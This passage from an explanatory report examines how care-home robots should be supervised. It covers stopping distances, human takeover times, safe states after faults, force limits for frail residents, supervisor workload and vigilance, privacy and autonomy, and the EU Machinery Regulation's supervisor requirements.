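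The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO has since merged that document into ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. The Robot Report announced the revised edition in February 2025 (*ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the calculation is now in a binding annex. But ISO 10218 excludes healthcare robots, domestic robots, service robots that deal with the public, and equipment for lifting people, so it does not require care homes to use the formula, although they can.

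Suppose a person and a robot are moving towards each other, the person at 1.6 m/s and the robot at 0.5 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 s, then brakes at a constant rate and stops in another 0.3 s.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walk while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.075 |
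| **Total before margins** | | **about 0.77** |

If the robot has no sensor for people and relies on a supervisor who needs 5 s to send the stop command, it travels 2.5 m before it begins to brake. A person who keeps walking toward it covers about 8.5 m in that time, so the two would have to start about 11 m apart, which is longer than most rooms in a care home.

The person's walking accounts for more than four-fifths of the 0.77 m. Slowing the robot still helps, mainly because a slower robot stops sooner, so the person has less time to approach. At 0.2 m/s with the same brakes, the distance falls to about 0.38 m.

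The assumed walking speed can affect the distance more than all the margins combined. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses margins that add up to 0.12 m for a robot arm. Because the workspace is small, it also assumes that people approach at only 0.8 m/s. In the corridor example, that assumption would shorten the distance by 0.32 m, far more than the 0.12 m the margins would add.

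The 1.6 m/s figure is the walking speed in ISO 13855, an older standard that uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010*, a catalogue summary, notes that the standard does not consider people who run, jump or fall. Most residents with a walking frame move much more slowly than 1.6 m/s, so a distance based on that speed gives them extra room. The same distance may be too short for a resident who stumbles towards the robot or a visiting grandchild who runs.

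The reaction time must also be the worst case. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that it has to include the longest time the software may take, the interval between sensor readings, and the effects of hardware faults. If a camera system usually recognises a person in 0.1 s but occasionally takes 0.6 s, the robot in the example needs 1.05 m more space than it would at 0.1 s.

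Corridors rarely have that much space. If the meal carrier is 60 cm wide and drives along one wall of its 1.8-metre corridor, a distance of 0.77 m leaves 43 cm for someone to walk past, which is too narrow for a person with a walking frame. The carrier therefore has to slow down or stop whenever it meets anyone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in factories, where a laser scanner monitors two zones. The robot slows as a person moves through the outer zone and stops when they reach the inner one.

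Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that standard systems stop robots more often than necessary because they treat a person's speed as constant. Their alternative also measures whether the person is speeding up or slowing down, and predicts how close the person and the robot will come during the robot's worst-case stop. The simpler and more cautious method is usually good enough for a care home, where an unnecessary stop might delay a meal by a minute, whereas in a factory each one loses money.

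### How quickly drivers take over

The largest body of evidence on human takeover comes from cars that drive themselves part of the time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, the car drove itself until it gave a warning or something happened on the road, and researchers timed how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button. The 520 average times, one for each group and condition, had a mean of 2.72 s and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s.

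The drivers with the slowest average had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it, so they may have been able to react faster. The fastest average, 0.87 s, came from drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people take longer when they have more time, perhaps because they check the mirrors and settle into position first. A measured takeover time therefore depends partly on how urgent the situation seemed.

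Several of the other findings are relevant to care:

- Drivers with a device in their hands averaged 3.61 s, compared with 2.54 s for the rest. Experiments that compared the two conditions directly found a gap of 1.33 s.
- Drivers were about 1 s faster the second time they had to take over.
- A sound or vibration led to responses about 1.4 s faster than a purely visual signal, though few studies compared them.
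- Drivers who had their eyes closed beforehand took about 1.2 s longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do, again in only a few studies.

A newer *systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies and reports that alerts cut takeover time by 64.7%, while displays projected into the driver's view cut it by 14.8%. The figure for alerts is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that an alert saved about 0.6 s, roughly a fifth of the average time. An operator can safely conclude that alerts help, but the size of the saving is too uncertain to build into a time budget.

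Averages also don't show the slowest responses, which matter most. If a care home has 60 s to respond and its carers take 20 s on average, the danger is that one night someone will take three minutes. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't establish how much time is safe. The averages left out drivers who never reacted, which makes people look faster than they were. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. A fast response may also be a bad one, since some drivers under time pressure braked or swerved dangerously.

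Age had no clear effect in the experiments that compared younger and older drivers. This is mildly reassuring where an older husband or wife supervises the robot. But the older groups had average ages between 37 and 71, and Zhang and colleagues recommend testing people over 80.

### What this says about a carer in another room

The drivers were already sitting at the controls, and most could see the road ahead. They knew they were in an experiment and could usually guess that they would have to do something. Their response times cover noticing the problem, understanding it and making a first movement. A care worker might first have to put down what they are carrying, make another resident safe, walk to a different room or find the right robot, and the drivers' times don't include any of these steps.

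An average of 2.72 s is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate for a carer across the building. A carer watching the robot with a thumb on the stop button may respond faster, as the drivers with the stop sign did, but one who is helping someone off the toilet will take longer and shouldn't rush. Lapses of attention over a long, quiet shift and supervisors sharing several robots make a timely takeover even less likely, and the driving averages don't measure either effect.

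The factors that sped drivers up or slowed them down are more likely to apply to carers than the number of seconds drivers took. Having their hands full slowed drivers down, and carers' hands are often full. A phone that rings or vibrates is a better alert than a light on a panel, and practice should help carers as it helped drivers.

An operator can measure its own takeover times by triggering harmless alerts at random hours, including at night and on weekends, and recording how long it takes for someone to do something that would have helped. If the time to harm is 60 s and 3 of 60 drills take longer, supervision would fail in about one emergency in twenty, even if the average time is much shorter. The results should include drills that no one answered.

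Network delay affects a remote supervisor twice, because both the picture and the command arrive late. If each is delayed by 0.3 s, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels an extra 30 cm. The wireless delay in the test by Ding and colleagues was only 0.03 to 0.04 s, but their robot stayed in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres with one access point. A robot that drives through a care home has to switch between access points, which adds delay.

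A lost connection is a bigger problem than a slow one because a supervisor can't correct a robot that no longer receives commands. The robot has to react by itself when messages stop arriving. Ding and colleagues cut a humanoid robot's connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. These twelve successes show that the method can work, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail in years of use.

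### What only an automatic stop can prevent

Collisions, pinched arms and toppling robots usually leave a person about a second to react, and sometimes half that. The fastest group average in the driving studies, 0.69 s, would be too slow for the collision in the table, even without counting the robot's braking time. A carer standing beside the robot therefore can't make up for a missing sensor, and only an automatic protective stop or a design that can't cause the injury can protect people from these hazards.

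Toppling is a special case because stopping the robot may come too late or make things worse. Once a humanoid has lost its balance, stopping its motors won't hold it up. The robot has to detect instability early, and people have to stay out of the area where it could land.

On-call supervision may be enough for missed medicine or for someone who is already on the floor, provided that a sensor or a routine check reveals the problem. The alert also has to reach somebody close enough to give the help needed. A daughter two hours away can phone her father about a missed dose, but she can't lift him off the floor.

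Choking lies in between. A carer at the table has enough time if she knows what to do, and a carer on the same floor may have enough if the alert comes at once. But the alert may not come, because a person with a fully blocked airway can't speak or cough, and a robot could mistake the silence for a pause between bites. If someone is at high risk of choking, the supervisor therefore needs to be in the room, watching.

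Many accidents can be handled safely only with both an automatic stop and a person. A protective stop can halt a gripper before it breaks an arm, but the arm is still trapped. Without the stop, a carer would have less than a second to act; with it, the carer may have several minutes to release the arm. This works only if the stopped robot is safe to leave as it is until the carer arrives.

### When stopping is dangerous

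Cutting the power to most factory machines is safe because they brake or coast to a halt and stay there without electricity or software. A humanoid that balances on two legs falls over when it loses power. Ding and colleagues call this difference the "fail-passive gap". The robot's safe state is to stand still and keep balancing, which depends on the same software that may have just failed.

Even a working humanoid can't always stop at once. If it brakes too hard, it may topple, and if one foot is in the air, it has to put that foot down first. Ding and colleagues could use established methods to calculate the reliability of the light curtain and safety controller, but not of the robot's ability to stop without falling. They don't claim that the whole system meets a certified safety level.

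Care robots on a stable base avoid this problem but have others. The useful test is to imagine the robot freezing at the worst moment of its task.

When a robot has half-lifted a person from bed, it must not let go, so its brakes need to hold the load if the power fails. Holding still is only a temporary solution, because the person may be frightened, in pain or short of breath in the sling. The safe state is the person's full weight back on a bed or chair. Lowering them requires either enough reserve power or a manual release that one carer can work alone. It also requires a clear surface underneath, so nobody should move the wheelchair away until the lift is over. The carer has to arrive within the time the person can tolerate hanging there, which may be a minute or two for someone with a weak heart.

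If a feeding robot's arm locks in place while the spoon is in the person's mouth, they may bite down on the spoon or jerk their head against it. Cutting the power might let the arm sag and drag the spoon against their teeth. It is usually better for the arm to withdraw the way it came in, but only slowly and with very little force, since the person's jaw may be closed. The arm reaches a safe state when the space in front of the face is empty. A spoon that detaches under a light pull would help someone who can turn their head, even if they can't lift a hand to push the arm away.

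A carrier that stops in a doorway blocks the way if a fire alarm sounds or a resident beyond the door collapses, even if it hurts nobody when it stops. The meal carrier's limits forbid it to run during a fire alarm, but it may already be halfway through the door when the alarm starts. Its safe state is beside a wall, away from any exit. It should therefore check that the far side is clear before it enters a doorway, and keep enough power to finish crossing. If it fails completely, one person must be able to release its brakes and push it aside.

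In all three cases, the robot has to move further to reach the safe state, so it needs some working power, sensing and control after the fault. If the fault has disabled those, a person has to complete the movement. An operator who wants the robot to work unsupervised must show that it can reach a safe state by itself after every serious fault, including one that occurs mid-task.

Research on feeding robots suggests that a robot can avoid some of these emergencies by waiting for the person's signal before it acts. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) examines a feeding robot that uses motion and chewing sensors in a pair of glasses to decide when the eater is ready. The robot pauses on its way to the mouth if the person seems to be chewing or talking. One participant said it "sometimes didn't pick up on the fact that I was still chewing", so they had to keep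 an eye on it. The study compared this with a method in which the robot waits until the eater opens their mouth. If the robot doesn't get that signal, it keeps waiting, which delays the meal but doesn't require anyone to take over in time.

Only two of the 17 people who tried these methods had motor impairments, and a person with dementia might open their mouth while it is still full. Waiting for a signal is still sound wherever the robot can wait safely. It doesn't help during a lift, because the person can't be left suspended for long.

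### Force limits and frail people

A robot can limit how hard it touches people instead of always stopping before contact. Engineers call this *power and force limiting*, and it is the only option for tasks that involve contact. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the robot may touch a person while moving as long as the energy it transfers stays below a threshold for that part of the body. Engineers convert the threshold into a maximum speed, using the stiffness of the body part and the moving masses of the robot and the person.

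*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) uses a simplified model in which the peak force of an impact rises in proportion to the speed, but only with the square root of the mass, so halving a robot's speed halves the force. Cutting its mass to a quarter has the same effect but is much harder.

ISO/TS 15066 lists contact limits for 29 places on the body. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 kept these limits in an informative, non-binding annex. The new edition also requires a specific assessment of contact with the face and head, which any feeding robot would need if the standard covered such robots. Behrens and colleagues had already described most of the limits as preliminary because they came from a literature survey. The pressure limits came from a study that pressed an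 object against 100 people.

To get better data on pain thresholds, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 places on the body, using a crank-driven rod for pinching and a pendulum for impacts. They increased the force until the person reported slight pain. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles just before contact. On medical advice, the researchers did not test the neck muscle, which lies close to vital nerves. Men and women had different pain thresholds at some of these places.

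Other studies tested narrower groups. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men for *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* covers 40 men, whose thresholds varied with age and build. At their most sensitive spot, pain began at an average of 23.7 newtons, about the weight of a 2.4 kg bag. The standard deviation was 16.7 newtons, so a man one standard deviation below average felt pain at 7 newtons, and a limit based on the average would let a robot hurt many healthy people.

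People typically tolerate about twice as much force in an impact as in a pinch, according to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*. A robot arm that only bumps a resident in open space may therefore hurt the same resident by pinning them against a wall or bed rail.

The limits rest on the assumption that pain comes well before injury. Behrens and colleagues confirmed this on their participants' arms and legs before testing more delicate parts of the body. In a frail person, injury can come first. Thin skin may tear under a force that barely hurts, and a person on blood thinners may bruise badly. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes may feel nothing. A person with dementia may feel pain but not say so, and could not have pressed the switch that ended a test.

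Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, also point out that when patients train with robots, limits from healthy adults do not carry over to elderly people or patients, whose illnesses can change how they feel pain and how far their joints move. They call for limits on forces at both the skin and the joints. A robot that bends a stiff elbow too far can injure the joint even if the pressure on the skin is low.

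A limit on force also does little to prevent falls. A gentle push at the hip might make a healthy adult step to the side but make a resident with poor balance fall and break a bone. A robot that doesn't need to touch people therefore protects them better by keeping its distance than by limiting its force.

Robots that lift, wash or exercise people have to touch them, and for much longer than a bump lasts. Bessler and colleagues point out that rehabilitation robots repeatedly load and unload the same tissue during prolonged contact with patients, and that little is known about the limits for this. A lifting sling that presses on the same patch of skin several times a day may cause a sore over some weeks, even if the force is far below the pain threshold. A carer has time to step in, but has to check the skin to notice the harm, because the robot's protective stop would never trigger.

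## Who supervises, how well, and at what cost

A carer who has to check a resident's skin after every lift will probably do it carefully in the first week. After two hundred lifts without a mark, she may glance at the sling and move on without checking the skin. The care plan still names her as the supervisor, and the home still relies on her to take over in time.

### Why a named supervisor may not be watching

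People pay less attention when little happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a clock face in small steps and report every double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. They had something to report every few minutes, whereas a carer watching a reliable delivery robot may have nothing to report for weeks.

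Each success also gives the supervisor a reason to watch less closely. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this with a flight simulator in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced Complacency* (1993). Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of the missed faults. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about four-fifths, presumably because the unreliable periods reminded them that it could fail. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. A carer who watches a robot while doing other work is most like the participants who caught about a third.

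An unreliable robot is still worse than a reliable one, even if the reliable robot's supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. If a robot makes a dangerous error once in 100 tasks and its supervisor catches 80% of the errors, 2 tasks in 1,000 go wrong. A robot that is ten times as reliable makes one such error in 1,000 tasks. If its supervisor is less alert and catches only a third of them, about 0.7 tasks in 1,000 go wrong. Residents are about three times as safe with the second robot, but an operator who assumed that the supervisor would stay as alert as before would have expected them to be ten times as safe.

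Supervisors can also lose track of a robot that does more of the work itself. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues, 2021), 20 people played the part of a caregiver checking on an older person remotely. From a separate room, they sent a robot with a screen and camera through a mock apartment. In one mode, they drove the robot with a mouse and it slowed down near obstacles. In the other, they clicked on a map and the robot found its own way.

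People performed better on the simpler tasks when the robot navigated by itself, but better on the more complex ones when they drove it. The results for workload and awareness of the surroundings followed the same pattern. A likely reason is that a person who drives has to look where the robot is going. The experiment was small, and a humanoid robot in the living room stood in for the older person, so it can't show how well people would notice that someone was in pain or afraid.

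Skills also fade without practice. A carer may learn to lower a stuck lift with the manual release and not need it until months later, when someone is suspended in the sling. The nursing home with the robot Temi had a milder version of this problem, because only one caregiver knew how to turn the robot off.

A home can counter some of this. The random drills used to measure takeover times also give carers practice and remind them that alerts can be real. Giving the supervisor a part of the task that she can't do without looking also helps. For example, a lifting robot might wait until she has put her hand under the strap and confirmed that it lies flat. If she only has to press a button to confirm that everything is all right, she will soon press it every time without checking.

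### How many robots one person can supervise

Supervision looks cheaper if one person can look after several robots. Two computer scientists, Olsen and Goodrich, proposed a simple estimate of how many:

*number of robots = 1 + NT ÷ IT*

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works well without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. If a robot works for 20 minutes between interventions and each one takes 2 minutes, the supervisor can help ten other robots before the first needs attention again, so she can supervise 11 in total.

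The estimate works only if the robots call for help one at a time. With 11 robots, the supervisor works through a 22-minute round without a pause, so each robot must call just as she finishes with the previous one. Real robots call when something goes wrong, which can happen to two of them at once.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a more realistic answer. Assume that each robot calls at random, that the working times and intervention times vary around their averages in the way mathematicians call exponential, and that a single supervisor answers calls in order. The chance that a new call finds her busy is then:

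*P(busy) = 1 − 1 ÷ S, where S is the sum of (N − 1)! ÷ (N − 1 − k)! × (IT ÷ NT)^k for k from 0 to N − 1*

N is the number of robots, and k is the number already waiting for help or getting it. The formula uses N − 1 because the robot that is calling can't be the one already keeping the supervisor busy. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller positive whole number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. For three robots, S is 1 + 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.01 = 1.22, and 1 − 1 ÷ 1.22 is about 0.18.

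| Robots | Chance that a call finds the supervisor busy | Average wait before she turns to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11 s |
| 3 | 18% | 24 s |
| 5 | 35% | 56 s |
| 11 | 79% | 4 min 17 s |

With the 11 robots that the simple estimate allows, nearly four calls in five have to wait. With three robots, the average wait is much shorter, but calls that the supervisor answers at once bring it down. About one call in nine still waits longer than a minute, and she then needs time to understand the scene and act. This delay is much more serious when a robot is feeding someone than when a carrier is waiting by a wall.

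Answering calls quickly requires a supervisor to be idle for much of her shift. With three robots, she spends only about 27% of it on calls. This idle time is expensive, and attention falls during it. Adding robots would keep her busier, but more residents would have to wait.

A real care home would probably do worse than the table suggests. Robots in one building share a network, so when it fails they all call for help at once. Robots and carers are also both busiest at mealtimes. Some interventions take far longer than average, for instance when the supervisor has to stay with a frightened resident. The formula also covers only the problems a robot reports, so a supervisor who answers every call within seconds can still miss a failure the robot has not detected.

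Ranking calls by urgency helps if the supervisor can safely leave the robot she is dealing with. An operator that buys supervision from an outside company should therefore ask how many robots each person covers at night, how often that person is already busy when a call comes in, and how long the longest waits were. The average response time alone would make supervising 11 robots at once look more acceptable than it is.

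### The carer in the room

A carer at the bedside can be the quickest supervisor and has the most information. She can feel a resident's arm stiffen, smell that something is wrong, and catch a falling cup. She also knows the resident, so she can tell a cry of pain from the groan he makes whenever he stands up.

A carer who supervises a robot usually has other work to do at the same time. If she is making the next bed, her attention is divided, like that of the people in the flight simulator who had to steer while they watched the gauges. A roster may show two staff on the corridor at lunchtime even though neither is free to supervise. An operator that relies on a carer for continuous supervision has to relieve her of other work during that time and count the time as part of the robot's cost.

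### The remote employee

A remote employee can watch robots full time, including at three in the morning, when a small care home has one carer on duty. But the employee sees the resident through a camera, often doesn't know them, and can't physically support them. If something goes wrong while a robot is lifting a resident, the employee can stop the robot but then has to find somebody in the building to help.

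The camera also lets a stranger see into the home. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 adults to imagine using four versions of the Stretch 3, an earlier model of the robot in the Marquis apartment. One was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was operated remotely by a professional, and one was operated by the user. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much control they would feel over each.

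The researchers then fitted a statistical model to participants' ratings of how in control they felt. It predicts a score of 3.4 for the robot that users operate themselves, 2.5 for the one they teach, and 1.5 for the autonomous one. The model's coefficients give a score of about 1.4 for the robot run by a professional, and participants' ratings for it did not differ significantly from those for the autonomous robot. A third party's involvement lowered the score by 2.0 points, more than twice as much as autonomous operation did. For users who trusted the professional, the predicted score rose to 2.6.

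Part of this may come from the survey's description of the service, in which the professional could log in whenever the robot was on. A service in which the resident has to let the employee in, as with a visitor at the door, might do better. The participants were also aged 18 to 34, so their scores are weak evidence of how an 85-year-old who already has carers walking in and out all day would respond. Their reasons are easy to understand at any age, though. Even for tasks as harmless as fetching the mail or watering plants, more than a third raised security or trust concerns, for instance that a stranger would see their packages and perhaps their address.

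Monitoring for safety conflicts most with privacy in the bathroom, where falls are a danger and people most want to be alone. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues asked caregivers and medical staff about a robot that uses a camera to detect falls in the bathroom, and an older person who asks it to stop filming. The medical staff worried about the person's dignity and wanted to respect the request immediately. The caregivers considered the observation necessary for their job, even if it might infringe on dignity and autonomy.

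Both groups have a point, because the caregivers are the ones who find the person on the floor. The study led to software that analyses a person's joint movements from camera images without storing the footage. This addresses the risk of leaked recordings, but the person still has to undress in front of a camera and trust what they have been told about it. A remote supervisor often doesn't need constant video. The robot's position, speed and load are enough to show that it is stuck, and the supervisor could request video only when an alert makes it necessary. A light and a sound would signal to the resident that someone is watching.

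### The care recipient

A clear-headed person in a sling has a strong reason to pay attention, and she feels the strap slip before anyone could see it. She also has the strongest claim to decide. Sorell and Draper, in a framework summarised by Zhong and Schmiedel, rank autonomy above safety, privacy and the other values that should guide a companion robot for older people who live alone. When researchers asked older adults and carers in several countries about conflicts between these values, the groups agreed with the ranking except where safety was at risk. Nearly every physical care task carries some risk, so the exception applies often, and somebody still has to decide how much risk justifies overriding her.

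People seem to want control of a robot most when the stakes are high. Participants in the survey by Yang and colleagues preferred autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medication after surgery, most ranked the robot they controlled themselves first, and the fully autonomous robot came last. But some doubted that they could control the robot well. The participants were young adults imagining the tasks, and someone with a tremor or severe fatigue would have more reason for doubt.

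A person may therefore want control of the robot and still be unable to supervise it. She needs a way to stop the robot that still works in an emergency. She can't give a voice command with a spoon in her mouth, or press a button on the armrest if the robot is holding her arm. The operator should test the stop with her in the position she will be in when using the robot, on both good and bad days.

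Robots that respond to a person's behaviour make supervision less tiring, but they can make people feel more in control than they are. Gupta and colleagues also examined a second feeding system, which 26 people without motor impairments had tried. The robot uses a camera to track small facial movements, head motion and gaze as signs of comfort or stress, and adjusts how fast it approaches and how close it comes. Thirteen of the 15 relevant comments described a feeling of control, although the users gave the robot no direct commands. That feeling is welcome during a meal, but it doesn't give users a way to stop the arm. A condition such as Parkinson's disease can leave a person's face still while they are frightened, and a system tuned on other faces might mistake this for calm. Such a robot needs a separate way for someone to stop it deliberately.

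A person with dementia may be unable to judge whether the robot is doing the right thing, or may forget that they can stop it. These abilities vary with the task and the time of day. A woman who can't follow her medication schedule may still know that her soup is too hot. The robot should stop if she says no or pushes its arm away, whatever her diagnosis. If she agrees to something that could injure her, someone else must also judge whether it should go ahead. When she refuses a tablet, the robot can't determine whether she has made a choice or is confused, so it should report the refusal to a person who can find out.

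### The case against constant supervision

If someone has to watch a care robot all the time, much of the reason for having it disappears. A man may want a robot to help him wash because he is tired of having other people in the bathroom. If the rule requires a carer to stand beside him anyway, or an employee to watch on camera, the supervision itself harms him by denying him the privacy he wanted.

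The labour of supervising a robot may also cancel its benefit. If a carer can feed a resident by hand in 20 minutes, and a robot takes 30 while the carer watches, the home pays for the robot and for ten extra minutes of the carer's time. The resident may still gain something if she likes deciding when the next bite comes, but the robot saves nobody else any work. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots for carrying supplies, getting patients into bed, checking vital signs and helping people move around. The caregivers generally liked the robots, especially for logistics and physically demanding work. They hoped for a lighter workload and also raised the need for human oversight, but it is hard to provide both if the caregivers have to do the overseeing.

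The argument for letting care robots work unsupervised is strongest at night. A woman may wake at three in the morning wanting a glass of water while the only carer on duty is two floors away with someone else. If the robot may not move without a supervisor, she can wait, go thirsty, or get up in the dark and risk a fall. On this view, the robot should be compared with the help she has at that hour, not with an attentive carer, and a ban on unsupervised work can cause injuries that reports about robots will not include.

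A supervisor who is bored, overloaded or busy elsewhere provides less protection than it seems, but the resident still gives up privacy and the home still pays wages. Such supervision may even do harm, because an operator that believes someone is watching may put off buying a better sensor.

### The case for a person at the bedside

People who think bodily care always needs a human present can answer most of this. Their best practical argument is that a robot reports only what its sensors can detect. When it turns someone in bed, the first sign of trouble may be a held breath, a grey face or a hand gripping the rail. An alert that depends on the robot recognising these signs will fail when the robot misinterprets them. And if a transfer fails halfway, someone strong enough has to finish it within minutes.

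There is also a moral argument against leaving care to robots alone, which does not depend on how good the robots are. Londoño and colleagues summarise the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe's view that care is a moral practice between people and shouldn't be reduced to tasks that a machine can automate. A carer who washes an old man can also ask how he slept and notice that he has lost weight. If a robot washes him alone, he may be just as clean, but he may miss the only conversation he would have had that morning.

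They would say that a home missing a carer on the night shift should hire one. Once a home shows that it can get through the night with a robot and no one in reach, its managers will be tempted to make the arrangement permanent. Each further task the robot does alone then makes the remaining staff look easier to cut. The robot would bring water to the woman who wanted it, but no one would come to help her if she had a stroke.

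The practical argument for keeping a person in the room seems decisive when a robot carries someone's weight or puts food into the mouth of someone who could choke. Help from another room may come too late, and a shortage of staff doesn't make the robot safer. But "bodily care" also includes holding a straw near the lips of a clear-headed person who can turn away, or brushing her hair. If she would prefer to be alone with the robot for these tasks, insisting on a witness protects her from very little and takes away privacy she values.

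The moral argument is right about what people lose, but it supports giving them company more than it supports supervising robots. A carer who stands behind a robot with her thumb on a stop button is not talking with anyone. If a delivery robot saves her twenty minutes, she could sit with a resident for that time, but whether she is allowed to depends on the home's staffing policy, not the robot's safety record.

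Opponents of constant supervision are right that a robot bringing the glass of water should be compared with what actually happens at three in the morning, but the comparison should include everything that happens. A robot that brings water safely but trips one resident a year on her way to the toilet may leave the home no better off. If the robot only replaces a resident's risky walk and the carer stays on duty, there is a good case for letting it work unsupervised.

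### What European law will ask of the supervisor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It will give European law its own definition of a supervisor for machines that move by themselves. The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". It defines an operator as anyone who runs, adjusts, cleans or repairs the machine, so a care worker could be one.

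A supervisor is the person responsible for supervising such a machine. The supervisory function is the equipment that makes this possible, which the regulation describes as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can send limited orders. This comes close to on-call supervision. The main requirements are:

- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
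- The machine must accept these orders only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.
- The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where.
- It must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention, including impending ones.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

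The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving it orders remotely. The machine must also either work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. It must do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. A care home can't fence off a corridor at lunchtime, so a robot carrying meals there would need to detect people.

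Technology may not yet be able to replace human supervision. Jean-Christophe Blaise of the French safety institute INRS discusses the problem in *Driverless mobile machines*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. Autonomous machines have no driver to prevent a collision, he writes, so something other than a person must do it. But he warns that safety scanners can't cover every situation a moving machine may meet, and that manufacturers have sold machines labelled as compliant before they were fully developed. For now, he thinks, safety depends heavily on measures such as keeping the working area clear and training people. He has in mind factories, building sites and fields, where employers can train everyone who comes near the machine, whereas a care home can train its staff but not residents with dementia.

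The rule about seeing the working area will be awkward in care. A robot that brings water at night works in someone's bedroom rather than a warehouse aisle, so a remote supervisor who wants to restart it there needs a view of the bed. Read literally, the rule also applies to stopping, so a supervisor who can no longer see the area couldn't use this function to stop the robot, and the robot would have to stop safely by itself.

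The requirement also doesn't guarantee a human supervisor. It applies only "where relevant", and the clause doesn't say when that is. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from the European farm-machinery industry, describes the requirement as a "possibility to have a supervisor". A manufacturer might therefore conclude from its risk assessment that its robot doesn't need a supervisory function.

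The second gap is staffing. The requirement covers how manufacturers design and build the machine. It ensures that an alert can reach a supervisor, but it doesn't limit how many robots she may supervise or how long she may take to respond. A robot with its supervisory function switched on could meet the requirement even if nobody was there to answer its alerts. The regulation allows countries to make rules protecting people while they use machinery, so each country may set its own staffing requirements.

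### Which care robots the rule will reach

A meal carrier in a care home is the clearest case because it moves while it works, it has an autonomous mode, and a business uses it. Under the preamble to the European Union's regulation, manufacturers should also allow for people's lack of experience with machinery, both when consumers may use a machine themselves and when a business normally uses it to provide them with a service. As worded, this would cover residents as well as private buyers.

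A similar robot sold to families may fall outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they come under the EU's rules on low-voltage electrical equipment or on radio equipment. The radio equipment rules cover products with Wi-Fi. The regulation doesn't mention care robots, so it is unclear whether a wheeled robot that fetches drinks in an apartment counts as an appliance, like a washing machine. If it does, the requirement for a supervisory function won't apply in private homes, where residents are most likely to be alone with the robot.

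The function is also required only for autonomous machines that move around, so a feeding arm clamped to a table would not need it. Where a more specific EU law covers the same risk, that law applies instead of the Machinery Regulation. Medical-device law may therefore cover some of the risks of a patient-transfer robot that counts as a medical device. Calling a product a robot doesn't show which rules the manufacturer followed, so an operator should ask to see the declaration of conformity, which must name them.

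A July 2026 amendment to EU law did not change the date when the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that the amendment moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment also gives 20 January 2027 as the date of application. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the AI requirements into the regulation, so a home that buys a delivery robot in early 2027 may get one with a supervisory function well before its AI rules are complete.

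## Whether the operator can explain how the robot fails

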